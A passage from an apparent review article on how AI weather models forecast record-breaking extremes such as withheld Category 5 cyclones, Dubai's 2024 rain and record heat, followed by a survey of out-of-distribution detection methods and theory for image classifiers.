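| Rand | A random 25%, none containing a Category 3–5 cyclone | About as good as Full |
| noTC | The 25% with a Category 3–5 cyclone anywhere in the tropics | Much too weak |
| noWP | Those with such a cyclone in the western Pacific | In that ocean, better than noTC but mostly worse than Full |
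| noNA | Those with such a cyclone in the North Atlantic | In that ocean, better than noTC but worse than Full |

The Rand version rules out the possibility that noTC did badly only because it had less data. Sun and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting values, for 25 models in all. Each model made 51 forecasts, from slightly different starting conditions, for each of 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

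One of the storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour within a day in 2023. The Full and Rand models forecast this rapid strengthening about a day late, and in almost all of their forecasts Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa. In all 255 noTC forecasts, Lee weakened at first and then slowly recovered, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Lee's pressure fell to 960 hPa in ERA5, according to an article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues in *SIAM News*.

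The noTC models behaved the same way with the other storms. If a forecast began a day before the storm's pressure fell to 988 hPa, the predicted storm strengthened for about a day and then almost stopped strengthening. If the forecast began a day after, when the real storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the predicted storm weakened towards pressures found in that data.

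The problem was not apparent from the models' output. Forecasters usually treat disagreement among forecasts as a sign of uncertainty, but all the noTC forecasts for Lee showed it weakening. Across the 20 storms, a few noTC forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. The standard scores did not reveal the problem either, because the noTC models were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms.

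The noTC training data included many pressures below 988 hPa, because Sun and colleagues deleted snapshots with pressures that low only if the low pressure was in the tropics. Storms outside the tropics often have equally low pressures, but they get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released when water vapour condenses. Very low pressure goes with very strong wind in the tropics, but the connection is much looser further north and south. The noTC models had therefore trained on pressures this low, but not in combination with the other features of a tropical cyclone.

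Sun and colleagues also checked whether the models failed because they had not learned the physics of cyclones. Well above the ground, the forces on the air circling a cyclone nearly balance:

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV

Here V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, g is gravity and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, and the right side is the outward push from the air's curved path and the planet's spin. The balance holds in ERA5, but it failed within about 200 kilometres of the centre in forecasts from both Full and noTC. Full's forecasts departed from the balance about as badly as noTC's but still predicted the storms fairly well, so the missing examples are a better explanation for noTC's failure than the lack of balance. Forcing a model's forecasts to satisfy the balance therefore might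 not help it with unseen storms.

The models whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean did much better. They forecast strengthening for every test storm in that ocean, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, noWP was about as good as Full. The models evidently transferred some of what they learned in one ocean to another, even though their inputs implicitly contain each storm's location.

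### Dubai's rain and other people's storms

The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 provided a similar test with a real event. ERA5 shows about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 kilometres on each side, compared with a maximum of 33 mm there between 1979 and 2020. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts from three AI models trained on data from that period: Google DeepMind's GraphCast, ECMWF's AIFS, and FuXi.

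| Model | Days ahead | Peak 12-hour rainfall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 8 | Over 40 mm |
| GraphCast | 5 | Over 50 mm |
| AIFS | 5 | Over 50 mm |
| FuXi | 5 | About 25 mm |
| FuXi | 1 | 44 mm |

Five days ahead, all three models predicted the storm's timing to within about 12 hours. AIFS was about as good as GraphCast seven to eight days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well, so the result shows that AI models can match physics-based models on such an event, but not that they can forecast one that physics-based models miss.

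Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could forecast more rain than a place has ever had in its training data. The model could extrapolate from weaker storms in the same place, or it could use similar storms elsewhere that were at least as strong, which is called translocation. They also distinguish two kinds of gray swan. A regional gray swan is stronger than anything in the training data for the place where it happens, but the data include a similar event at least as strong somewhere else. A global gray swan is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the data. Only a global gray swan tests extrapolation, because a model can forecast a regional one by translocation.

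By these definitions, Dubai's rain was a regional gray swan. It came from an ordinary type of mid-latitude storm, and many such storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had brought as much rain or more. Around Dubai, the humidity and the northward wind had each reached similar levels before, but the local record had no example of both being so high together. Similarly, the solar program's data had no example of output at half its usual level under a clear sky.

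To test whether GraphCast had relied on storms elsewhere, Sun and colleagues trained it further on altered data from 2008 to 2017. They left Dubai's rainfall unchanged but capped rainfall in similar storms everywhere else at 30 mm in 12 hours. The retrained model still forecast the Dubai storm's winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly more than 30 mm. This suggests that the original forecast depended at least partly on storms elsewhere, because the data on Dubai's own weaker storms had not changed.

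This is good evidence that distant storms affected the Dubai forecast, but weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate. The cyclone experiment omitted strong cyclones, whereas this one kept the conditions for heavy rain and paired them with false, lower totals. Even a model capable of extrapolating would therefore have learned to forecast about 30 mm. A better test would remove the heavy storms and train GraphCast from scratch, which Sun and colleagues considered too expensive.

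Their other evidence comes from rain near the top of the worldwide range. They took the five heaviest rainfalls from storms of this type between 2020 and 2023, each with 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included a similar storm with 126 mm, so these were not gray swans. Yet its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm. A model that underpredicts rainfall this much within the range of its training data seems unlikely to predict heavier rainfall well.

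Such shortfalls are due partly to rarity and partly to AI models' tendency to blur small features, which are common in rain. If a model forecasts a cloudburst 50 kilometres from where it happens, standard training penalises it both for the rain that didn't fall and the rain it missed, so it scores better by spreading a moderate amount over a wide area. FuXi's training rewarded accuracy over long sequences of steps, which encourages blurring. Its one-day forecast for Dubai exceeded the local maximum of 33 mm, so Sun and colleagues attribute its poor five-day forecast mostly to blurring. They accept that blurring could also hide some ability to extrapolate.

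### Thousands of broken records

Single storms may be unrepresentative, so in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every record broken in 2020 on land outside Antarctica. For each of about 244,000 grid cells and each calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind from 1979 to 2017 as the records. In 2020, heat records were broken 162,751 times, cold records 32,991 times and wind records 53,345 times. The broken heat records amount to about one in 1,100 of the temperatures they checked. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells on several days, so there were far fewer separate events than broken records.

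They compared GraphCast, FuXi and another AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over the whole year, most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES. For record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate than all of them at almost every forecast range, and its lead was largest a few days ahead. The AI models also predicted fewer records than occurred.

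The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool on record-hot days and too warm on record-cold days. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES had much less of this bias, and its errors on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compared several AI models and found that they flatten extremes by different amounts. During the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, AIFS showed almost no flattening, and models with similar architectures differed widely, which suggests that training matters more than architecture. All the models flattened cold extremes much more than hot ones.

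Zhang and colleagues graded these forecasts only where a record fell, which can make a good forecast look bad, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather each give a single forecast, and they are trained to predict the average of what could happen. Suppose today's conditions could lead to ten equally likely outcomes on Saturday. In nine the temperature reaches 38°C, and in one it reaches 44°C, which would break the local record of 41°C. The average is 38.6°C, so if the tenth outcome happens, that forecast is 5.4°C too low. Even a perfect forecast of the average will have larger errors of this kind the further the weather goes past the record. HRES simulates one possible future, so it will sometimes show the full 44°C.

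To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues also compared errors in cases where both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one happened. HRES still had smaller errors. Averaging cannot easily explain this result, because the true average, given everything known when the forecast starts, has the smallest expected squared error in any set of cases chosen from the forecasts alone. GraphCast's forecasts therefore had some other fault, at least in this set. The set was much smaller than the main one and covered only one AI model.

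### Asking for a probability

Two papers from October 2026 avoid the problem by grading probabilities. They use newer AI models that produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. In the example above, a good ensemble of ten forecasts would include one at 44°C, giving the record a 10% chance. The papers compare these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on all cases, with scores that penalise both false alarms and misses.

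*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models on record heat in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a 24% better Brier score than the physics-based ensemble. Records happened about 1.5 times as often as the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied, but almost exactly as often as WeatherNext 2's implied. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

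Those last figures count only records that happened, so an ensemble with one extremely hot member would miss none of them. A standard statistical correction also cut the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected forecasts overestimated the probability of records. WeatherNext 2 still did better on the scores that include false alarms.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, asked whether this advantage disappears as the weather moves further past the record. They measured the margin in units of local variability:

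depth = (x − r) / s

A record's depth is (x − r)/s, where x is the new value, r is the old record for that place and month, and s is the standard deviation of that month's highest values from year to year. If the old record is 40°C and s is 1.5°C, a temperature of 43°C has a depth of 2. In tests, four AI ensembles outperformed the physics-based one on heat and cold at almost every depth and forecast length. For heat, their advantage grew with depth, partly because the physics-based ensemble forecast too many very deep records. For wind, their advantage shrank with depth and on longer forecasts.

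The two papers thus found opposite errors in the same physics-based ensemble, but they used different reconstructions of past weather. Wessel and colleagues graded against ECMWF's operational analyses, and Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly against ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined the single-number forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only this reference can reverse the ranking of the models. Zhang and colleagues had followed common practice by grading most of their AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analyses, but they also found HRES ahead when they used the same reference for both.

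The period the records cover matters too. Wessel and colleagues used records from 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data through 2021, and that data may already have included temperatures that later counted as record-breaking. Van Velthoven and colleagues used records up to 2021, so each new record in 2022 was outside the local range in every model's training data.

These records are local, however, and a record-warm January day in Siberia may be cooler than an ordinary one in France. Most of the new records were therefore within the worldwide range of temperatures, and a model could have forecast them by translocation. Zhang and colleagues interpreted their results as a failure to extrapolate, but the later papers show that this conclusion doesn't apply to the newer ensembles. Success on local records is still compatible with the failure of the noTC models, whose training data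 included no strong tropical cyclones from anywhere in the world.

### Newer models and real cyclones

AI ensembles have also become very good at forecasting real cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) compares WeatherNext 2 (FGN) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on storms from 2025. Of the 53 storms initially considered, it includes the 41 that enough members of each ensemble reproduced. For about 90% of these, FGN gave the places where the storm went a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. However, FGN underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. The test included only storms that formed, so it could not count false alarms about storms that never did.

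The result for storm paths is only weak evidence about whether a model can predict strengths beyond those in its training data. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are not rare. The noTC models also forecast the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the Full models did, but got the storms' strength badly wrong.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind system that deals with the weak winds directly. It was trained on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones as well as on global weather data. The database gives the measured strength of each storm, which the coarser global data understate. For storms in 2023 and 2024, the system's average error in position five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble. Its wind forecasts three days ahead were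 3.75 knots more accurate than those of the specialised American hurricane model HAFS, an improvement that Alet and colleagues equate to ten years of progress in physics-based forecasting.

WeatherNext Cyclones also improved forecasts of rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots within a day, as Hurricane Lee's did. Alet and colleagues scored these forecasts by dividing the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. WeatherNext Cyclones scored 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for the best earlier models. The US National Hurricane Center began using the model's forecasts during the 2025 season.

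Alet and colleagues say their results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extreme events, but the results show this only for kinds of extremes already in the training data. For each test year, the team retrained the system on data through the end of the previous year, so the test storms were new, but the training data still included decades of earlier Category 5 storms. To repeat the withheld-storm test, they would have to delete all Category 3–5 cyclones from both data sources, retrain the system, and check whether it still forecast strong storms.

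A good average error cannot replace that test, because unprecedented storms make up a tiny part of any average. Suppose a model makes 1,000 wind speed forecasts and is wrong by 10 knots on all but 10 of them, which are for an unprecedented storm and are wrong by 60 knots. Its average error is 10.5 knots. A second model that is wrong by 12 knots on every forecast has a worse average, even though it forecasts the unprecedented storm much more accurately. If the test period included no unprecedented storms, even a detailed breakdown of the results would not reveal that advantage.

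WeatherNext Cyclones can produce 1,000 forecasts in minutes, which helps with unlikely storms. If a storm has a 0.5% chance of appearing in each forecast, an ensemble of 50 has a 22% chance of including it, while an ensemble of 1,000 has a 99% chance. But more forecasts will not help if the model cannot produce such a storm at all, and none of the 255 noTC forecasts for Lee came close to its actual strength.

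The withheld-storm test used only one older model, which makes single forecasts. Sun and colleagues expected the result to apply to newer models but did not show that it does. The test also required the model to extrapolate from Category 2 storms to Category 5 storms. Current models are trained on many Category 5 storms, and the next record-breaking storm may be only slightly stronger than those, so a model that fails the test might still forecast it. Sun and colleagues argue that anyone who claims an AI model can extrapolate should now have to demonstrate it.

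### Manufacturing extremes for training and planning

If AI models need examples of extreme storms, researchers can try to generate them. Using another AI model to do this is risky, because it may also be unable to go beyond its own training data. Sun and colleagues therefore prefer physics-based simulations, but an ordinary simulation produces a once-in-a-thousand-years event only about once in a thousand simulated years.

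Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, reduced the computation needed by using an AI model to guide a physics-based one. They ran 400 simulations of a summer side by side. At set times, the AI model forecast which were heading for a heatwave over a chosen region. The program then copied those simulations, with slight changes, and stopped the others. Each copy counts for less in the final sum, so the copying does not exaggerate the probability of a heatwave. If the program makes four copies of a simulation, for example, each has a quarter of the original's weight.

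The method was tested on PlaSim, a climate model simple enough to run for 50,000 summers as a check. With 400 guided simulations, the method correctly estimated the strength of heatwaves that occur once in 50,000 years. Without guidance, 400 simulations gave reliable estimates only for heatwaves that occur about once in 50 years or more often. For heatwaves that occur once in 10,000 years, the method needed roughly a hundredth of the computing that ordinary simulation did. Extreme value theory, applied to the same amount of data, gave a range that included the right answer but was up to four times as wide as the method's.

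When Lancelin and colleagues used the AI model alone to simulate 50,000 summers, it gave the wrong frequencies even for heatwaves that occur every few decades. But it could still identify which simulations were becoming hotter, while the physics-based model, PlaSim, ran the simulations themselves. The resulting probabilities are correct only for PlaSim's climate. To estimate probabilities for the real climate, researchers would need to use the method with a more realistic model.

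Other researchers start from a real storm and look for small changes that would have made it worse. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used Hurricane Fiona, which moved north across the Atlantic to Canada in 2022. They wanted a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the east coast of the United States in 2012. Their weather model, which combines physics with machine learning, can calculate how each part of the starting conditions affects the pressure at a chosen point two days later. They made 1,000 small adjustments to the conditions to lower the pressure off the mid-Atlantic coast, while penalising large changes. The altered Fiona turned west and reached a pressure of 919 hPa, compared with Sandy's 940.

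The method shows that such a storm is possible in the model, but not how likely it is. Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of about the same size to the starting conditions, and none produced a similar storm. The result also depends on how heavily they penalised changes. With a penalty five times as large, the storm only matched Sandy. Their model's grid is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, and it made even the real Fiona far too weak.

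City engineers need hourly rainfall scenarios because a storm's timing affects how high a river rises. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* presents StormGen, an AI model that takes the start of a storm in southeast Texas and generates many versions of the rest. To test it on withheld storms, its developers removed from the training data the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They then gave StormGen the first hours of each storm period and had it generate 32 continuations.

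For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. From a single hour of Harvey's rain, StormGen generated storms lasting 32 to 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available record of the real storm. This is more encouraging than the FourCastNet result, but the task was easier. StormGen's users tell it to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict one from the weather. A withheld storm also didn't have to exceed every training storm in duration or intensity, because it could be extreme in its combination of the two.

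A set of possible storms can help planners even if nobody knows which will happen. In two Houston catchments, 12 historical storms covered 60% of the combinations of flood size and timing found in withheld floods. Adding generated storms raised this to 76%. The model's developers warn against treating generated storms as extra years of data. An engineer can use thousands of them to check whether a drain would overflow, but not to estimate how often it would, because the model was trained on only ten years of rain.

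## Image classifiers faced with unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. Given a photograph of a teapot, it still picks one of those classes. Researchers would like it to flag the teapot as unlike anything in its training data, so unexpectedness is judged against that data. The classifier only has to recognize an unfamiliar image when it receives one, and isn't expected to predict it in advance, as forecasters try to do with storms.

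### The standard test

Researchers train a classifier on images from one dataset, then show it a mixture of new images from that dataset and images from a different one. A common training dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The unfamiliar images might come from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and reusing existing datasets in this way.

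A detector gives higher scores to images that seem more familiar and flags every image below a chosen threshold. Suppose three familiar images score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two unfamiliar images score 0.90 and 0.60. With a threshold of 0.80, the detector catches one unfamiliar image and wrongly flags one familiar image. Raising the threshold to 0.92 catches both unfamiliar images without adding a false alarm, but raising it to 0.97 adds a second false alarm.

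Researchers use the AUROC, which conflict forecasters call AUC, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The example has six possible pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, and the familiar image scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Another common measure is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar images pass.

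### Classifier confidence

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. A neural network ends by calculating one number for each class, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the number for class k, and the sum runs over all the classes. If an image's numbers for cat, truck and ship are 5, 2 and 0, the probability of "cat" is 95%. If a second image's numbers are 1, 0 and 0, it is 58%. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest probability as the score, so the second image is more likely to be flagged.

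These probabilities are misleading if taken at face value. They always add up to 1 across the known classes, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these", just as the coin's observer had no entry for it landing on its edge. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

The method can still work, because confidence is usually even higher for familiar images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes, yet the AUROC was 0.95. The method worked less well for the digit classifier, which had an average confidence of 92% on printed letters and an AUROC of 0.85.

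Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw outputs, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Outputs of 5, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as 105, 102 and 100. Some later detectors therefore use the largest raw output as the score.

### Distance from the training examples

Other detectors use an earlier stage of the network. Before it calculates the class numbers, the network reduces each image to a list of numbers called features, which may correspond to fur, wheels or straight edges. Images of one class tend to have similar features, so a detector might identify an unfamiliar image by checking whether its features are far from those of every class.

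The usual method takes four steps. The detector computes the average features of each class in the training data, measures how the features vary around those averages, calculates how far a new image is from each class, and keeps the distance to the nearest one. It normally uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large only if the feature rarely varies that much:

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

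Here f is the new image's list of features, μ is the class average and Σ describes how the features vary together. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1, another has a standard deviation of 10, and the two are uncorrelated. A difference of 5 from the average adds 25 to the squared distance if it is in the first feature, but the same difference in the second adds only 0.25.

### When strangers look more likely than the training data

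A third method uses a generative model instead of a classifier. The model learns the distribution of the training images well enough to produce new ones. Many such models can also calculate any image's likelihood, meaning its probability density under the learned distribution. The obvious rule is to flag images with low likelihood, or equivalently high surprisal.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that this rule can fail completely. They trained a generative model called Glow on several image sets and calculated its average surprisal per pixel value on new images.

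| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 2.39 |
| Pictures of clothing | New pictures of clothing | 2.96 |
| Pictures of clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average image of a house number had about 3,300 bits less surprisal than the average new photograph of the kind the model was trained on. A filter that rejected images with high surprisal would have accepted house numbers more readily than frogs and trucks. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. Yet the images Glow generated never looked like house numbers.

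Nalisnick and colleagues found that the house numbers had roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but varied less around them. When they greyed the images, which moves every pixel towards the middle of the range, the likelihood rose. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per pixel value.

In a bell curve with many dimensions, samples almost never fall near the point with the highest likelihood. For example, if 1,000 independent numbers are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the likelihood is highest when all of them are zero. But each number's square averages 1, so the squares add up to about 1,000, and a typical sample lies √1,000, or about 32 standard deviations, from that point. Nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34 standard deviations away. The chance of one lying within 25 is less than one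 in 10²⁰, because hundreds of the numbers would have to be unusually small at once.

The densest point still has a density e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical sample, so its surprisal is 721 bits lower. If the 1,000 numbers were pixel brightnesses, with zero as medium grey, the most likely single picture would be a plain grey square. A detector that flags low-likelihood inputs would rate that square as the most familiar picture possible, although the model would almost never generate it.

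### Typicality and its critics

If familiar images have surprisals close to an average value, a detector can flag images whose surprisal is too far above or below it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) built a test on this idea in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They compared the average surprisal of a batch of new images with that of the training images, and flagged the batch if the two differed by more than a set margin. They chose the margin by drawing many batches from familiar images they had held back, so that only about 1% of familiar batches would be flagged by mistake.

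With the model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten. Larger batches help because random differences between images average out. However, a filter in front of a classifier usually has to check each image alone. Testing images in batches is more useful when the whole stream of inputs has changed, as when the rules of a game change, than when one strange image appears among thousands of ordinary ones.

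The typicality test also fails when unfamiliar images have about the same surprisal as the training images. When the researchers trained Glow on celebrity faces and tested it on CIFAR-10, the surprisals of the two sets overlapped so closely that the test could not separate them, even in batches of 200 images.

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that typicality rests on an arbitrary choice. A version of their example uses a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, but its probability is only about one in three trillion, and the coin will usually land heads close to 75 times. The typicality test accepts sequences with about 75 heads and rejects all heads. But replacing one accepted sequence of 75 heads with all heads would give a set of the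 same size that is slightly more probable, because all heads is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. High probability and small size therefore don't explain why a detector should prefer the typical set.

They also dispute the explanation based on bell curves. It implies that the source of CIFAR-10 would very rarely produce a house number, but nobody expects it to produce one however long it runs. A simpler explanation is that the model has made a small error. Suppose the true source produces a million different photographs with equal probability, and the model wrongly moves 1% of the total probability to 10,000 house numbers. Each house number then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any photograph, even though 99% of the images the model generates would be photographs. If there were only 100 house numbers, moving 0.01% of the probability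 would be enough to make each one more likely than any photograph.

On this account, the typicality test can be useful, but only because it corrects for a known mistake in the models. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) notes that a related score, based on how steeply the likelihood changes around an image, has performed very well on several benchmarks despite the criticism. Both sides expect typicality to help in some cases, so such results don't settle the dispute.

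Even a perfect model might not detect anomalies reliably either, because density depends on how the data are described, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are equally likely to have any length up to 10 cm. Measured by side length, squares of 1 cm and 9 cm have equal density. Measured by area, the small square has nine times the density of the large one, so a detector could rank the same squares differently. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that an impossible input has zero density however it is described. A square with 12 cm sides, for example, has zero density by either measure. Density can therefore identify inputs the source could never produce, if the model is accurate for them, but it is a poor guide to which possible inputs are strange.

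### What can be learned from familiar examples alone

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that no detector can work for every source of unfamiliar images. A detector reduces each image to a single score, and there is always some other source whose images produce the same distribution of scores as the familiar ones. The detector can only guess whether an image is familiar or came from that source.

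In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked under what conditions an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It calls detection learnable for a collection of situations if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best achievable performance in every situation as the number of examples grows.

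Detection is not learnable if the collection includes every possible situation. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap. Suppose a faulty shutter makes a tenth of familiar photographs completely black, and all the unfamiliar images are black too. If fewer than one image in 11 is unfamiliar, accepting the black images as familiar causes the fewest mistakes. If unfamiliar images are more common than that, flagging the black images is better. The familiar examples don't show how common unfamiliar images will be, so no number of them can determine the right choice.

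Even when familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap, a detector can't always learn to tell them apart. It has a finite set of training examples, and the images that fall between two familiar ones could be familiar or unfamiliar. For detectors built from a standard kind of neural network, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little in practice. The number of possible images the size of those in CIFAR-10 has about 7,400 digits, and the theorem guarantees success only as the number of training examples grows without limit.

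Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. Their theory supports several existing methods, including classifier confidence, under suitable conditions. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. The longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the analysis to the AUROC.

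*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper and identifies more cases in which detection is possible. In one, every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover the familiar inputs more fully. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, researchers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

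It is hard to choose a distance measure for which the assumption is true. Moving a photograph of a dog a few pixels to the left can change thousands of pixel values without changing what it shows. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the necessary gap may exist in a well-trained network's features, which would help explain why detectors do better in practice than the pessimistic theorems imply. But the network learned those features for another purpose, and they may leave out whatever distinguishes an unfamiliar input from familiar ones.

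### Whether classifiers answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem undermines the whole approach. A classifier's confidence shows how sure it is of its choice among the known classes, and distance shows whether an image's features are unusual, but neither shows whether the image came from a different source than the training images.

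Researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. Training had not rewarded it for learning what separates the two, because any sign of an animal was enough to rule out aeroplanes and trucks. Using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

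A classifier can have low confidence on familiar images and high confidence on unfamiliar ones. Some photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug. A classifier is rightly unsure which label to give such a picture, even though the picture is familiar. When Li and colleagues used only pictures like these as the familiar images, confidence-based scores distinguished them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, using thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

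Larger networks with broader training detect unfamiliar images better because they learn more kinds of features. To find out how much room for improvement is left, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector never has the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with features from DINOv2, one of the largest networks, the classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect on a difficult set of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible. A more flexible classifier might reduce it somewhat, since theirs could only separate the two groups with a straight boundary, but it would still need examples of the unfamiliar images.

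Engineers can supply such examples during training. In outlier exposure, they train the classifier to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most of the tests that Li and colleagues ran, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects seen in new conditions. Engineers can also add a class called "anything else". The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which have more in common with porcupines than with cups.

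Li and colleagues argue that generative models also measure the wrong thing. Suppose familiar measurements follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a curve of the same width centred on 2. Flagging measurements with low density under the true curve for familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86. Using a badly wrong curve, centred far to the left, raises it to 0.92, because that curve ranks larger measurements as more unfamiliar. The less accurate model of the familiar data is therefore the better detector here, but we can't tell that without knowing where the unfamiliar measurements lie.

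Li and colleagues want new methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different source. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how likely the input would be if it did come from a different source, so any such method needs assumptions about inputs from other sources. The proofs by Fang and colleagues and by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath support the same conclusion. These results are evidence against a universal detector, but a detector could still be useful where engineers know roughly what kinds of unfamiliar inputs to expect. The work of Garov and Chaudhuri also partly supports feature-based detectors. Such a detector can succeed without addressing whether an input comes from a different source if unfamiliar inputs happen to lie far from the training examples, though they did not in the experiment with dogs.

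### Who chooses the strangers

Published scores therefore depend heavily on which unfamiliar images the researchers chose. *AOE* (2026) reports AUROCs for outlier exposure and two variants, MixOE and DOE. The familiar images come from CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Strangers | Outlier exposure | MixOE | DOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.767 | 0.782 | 0.755 |
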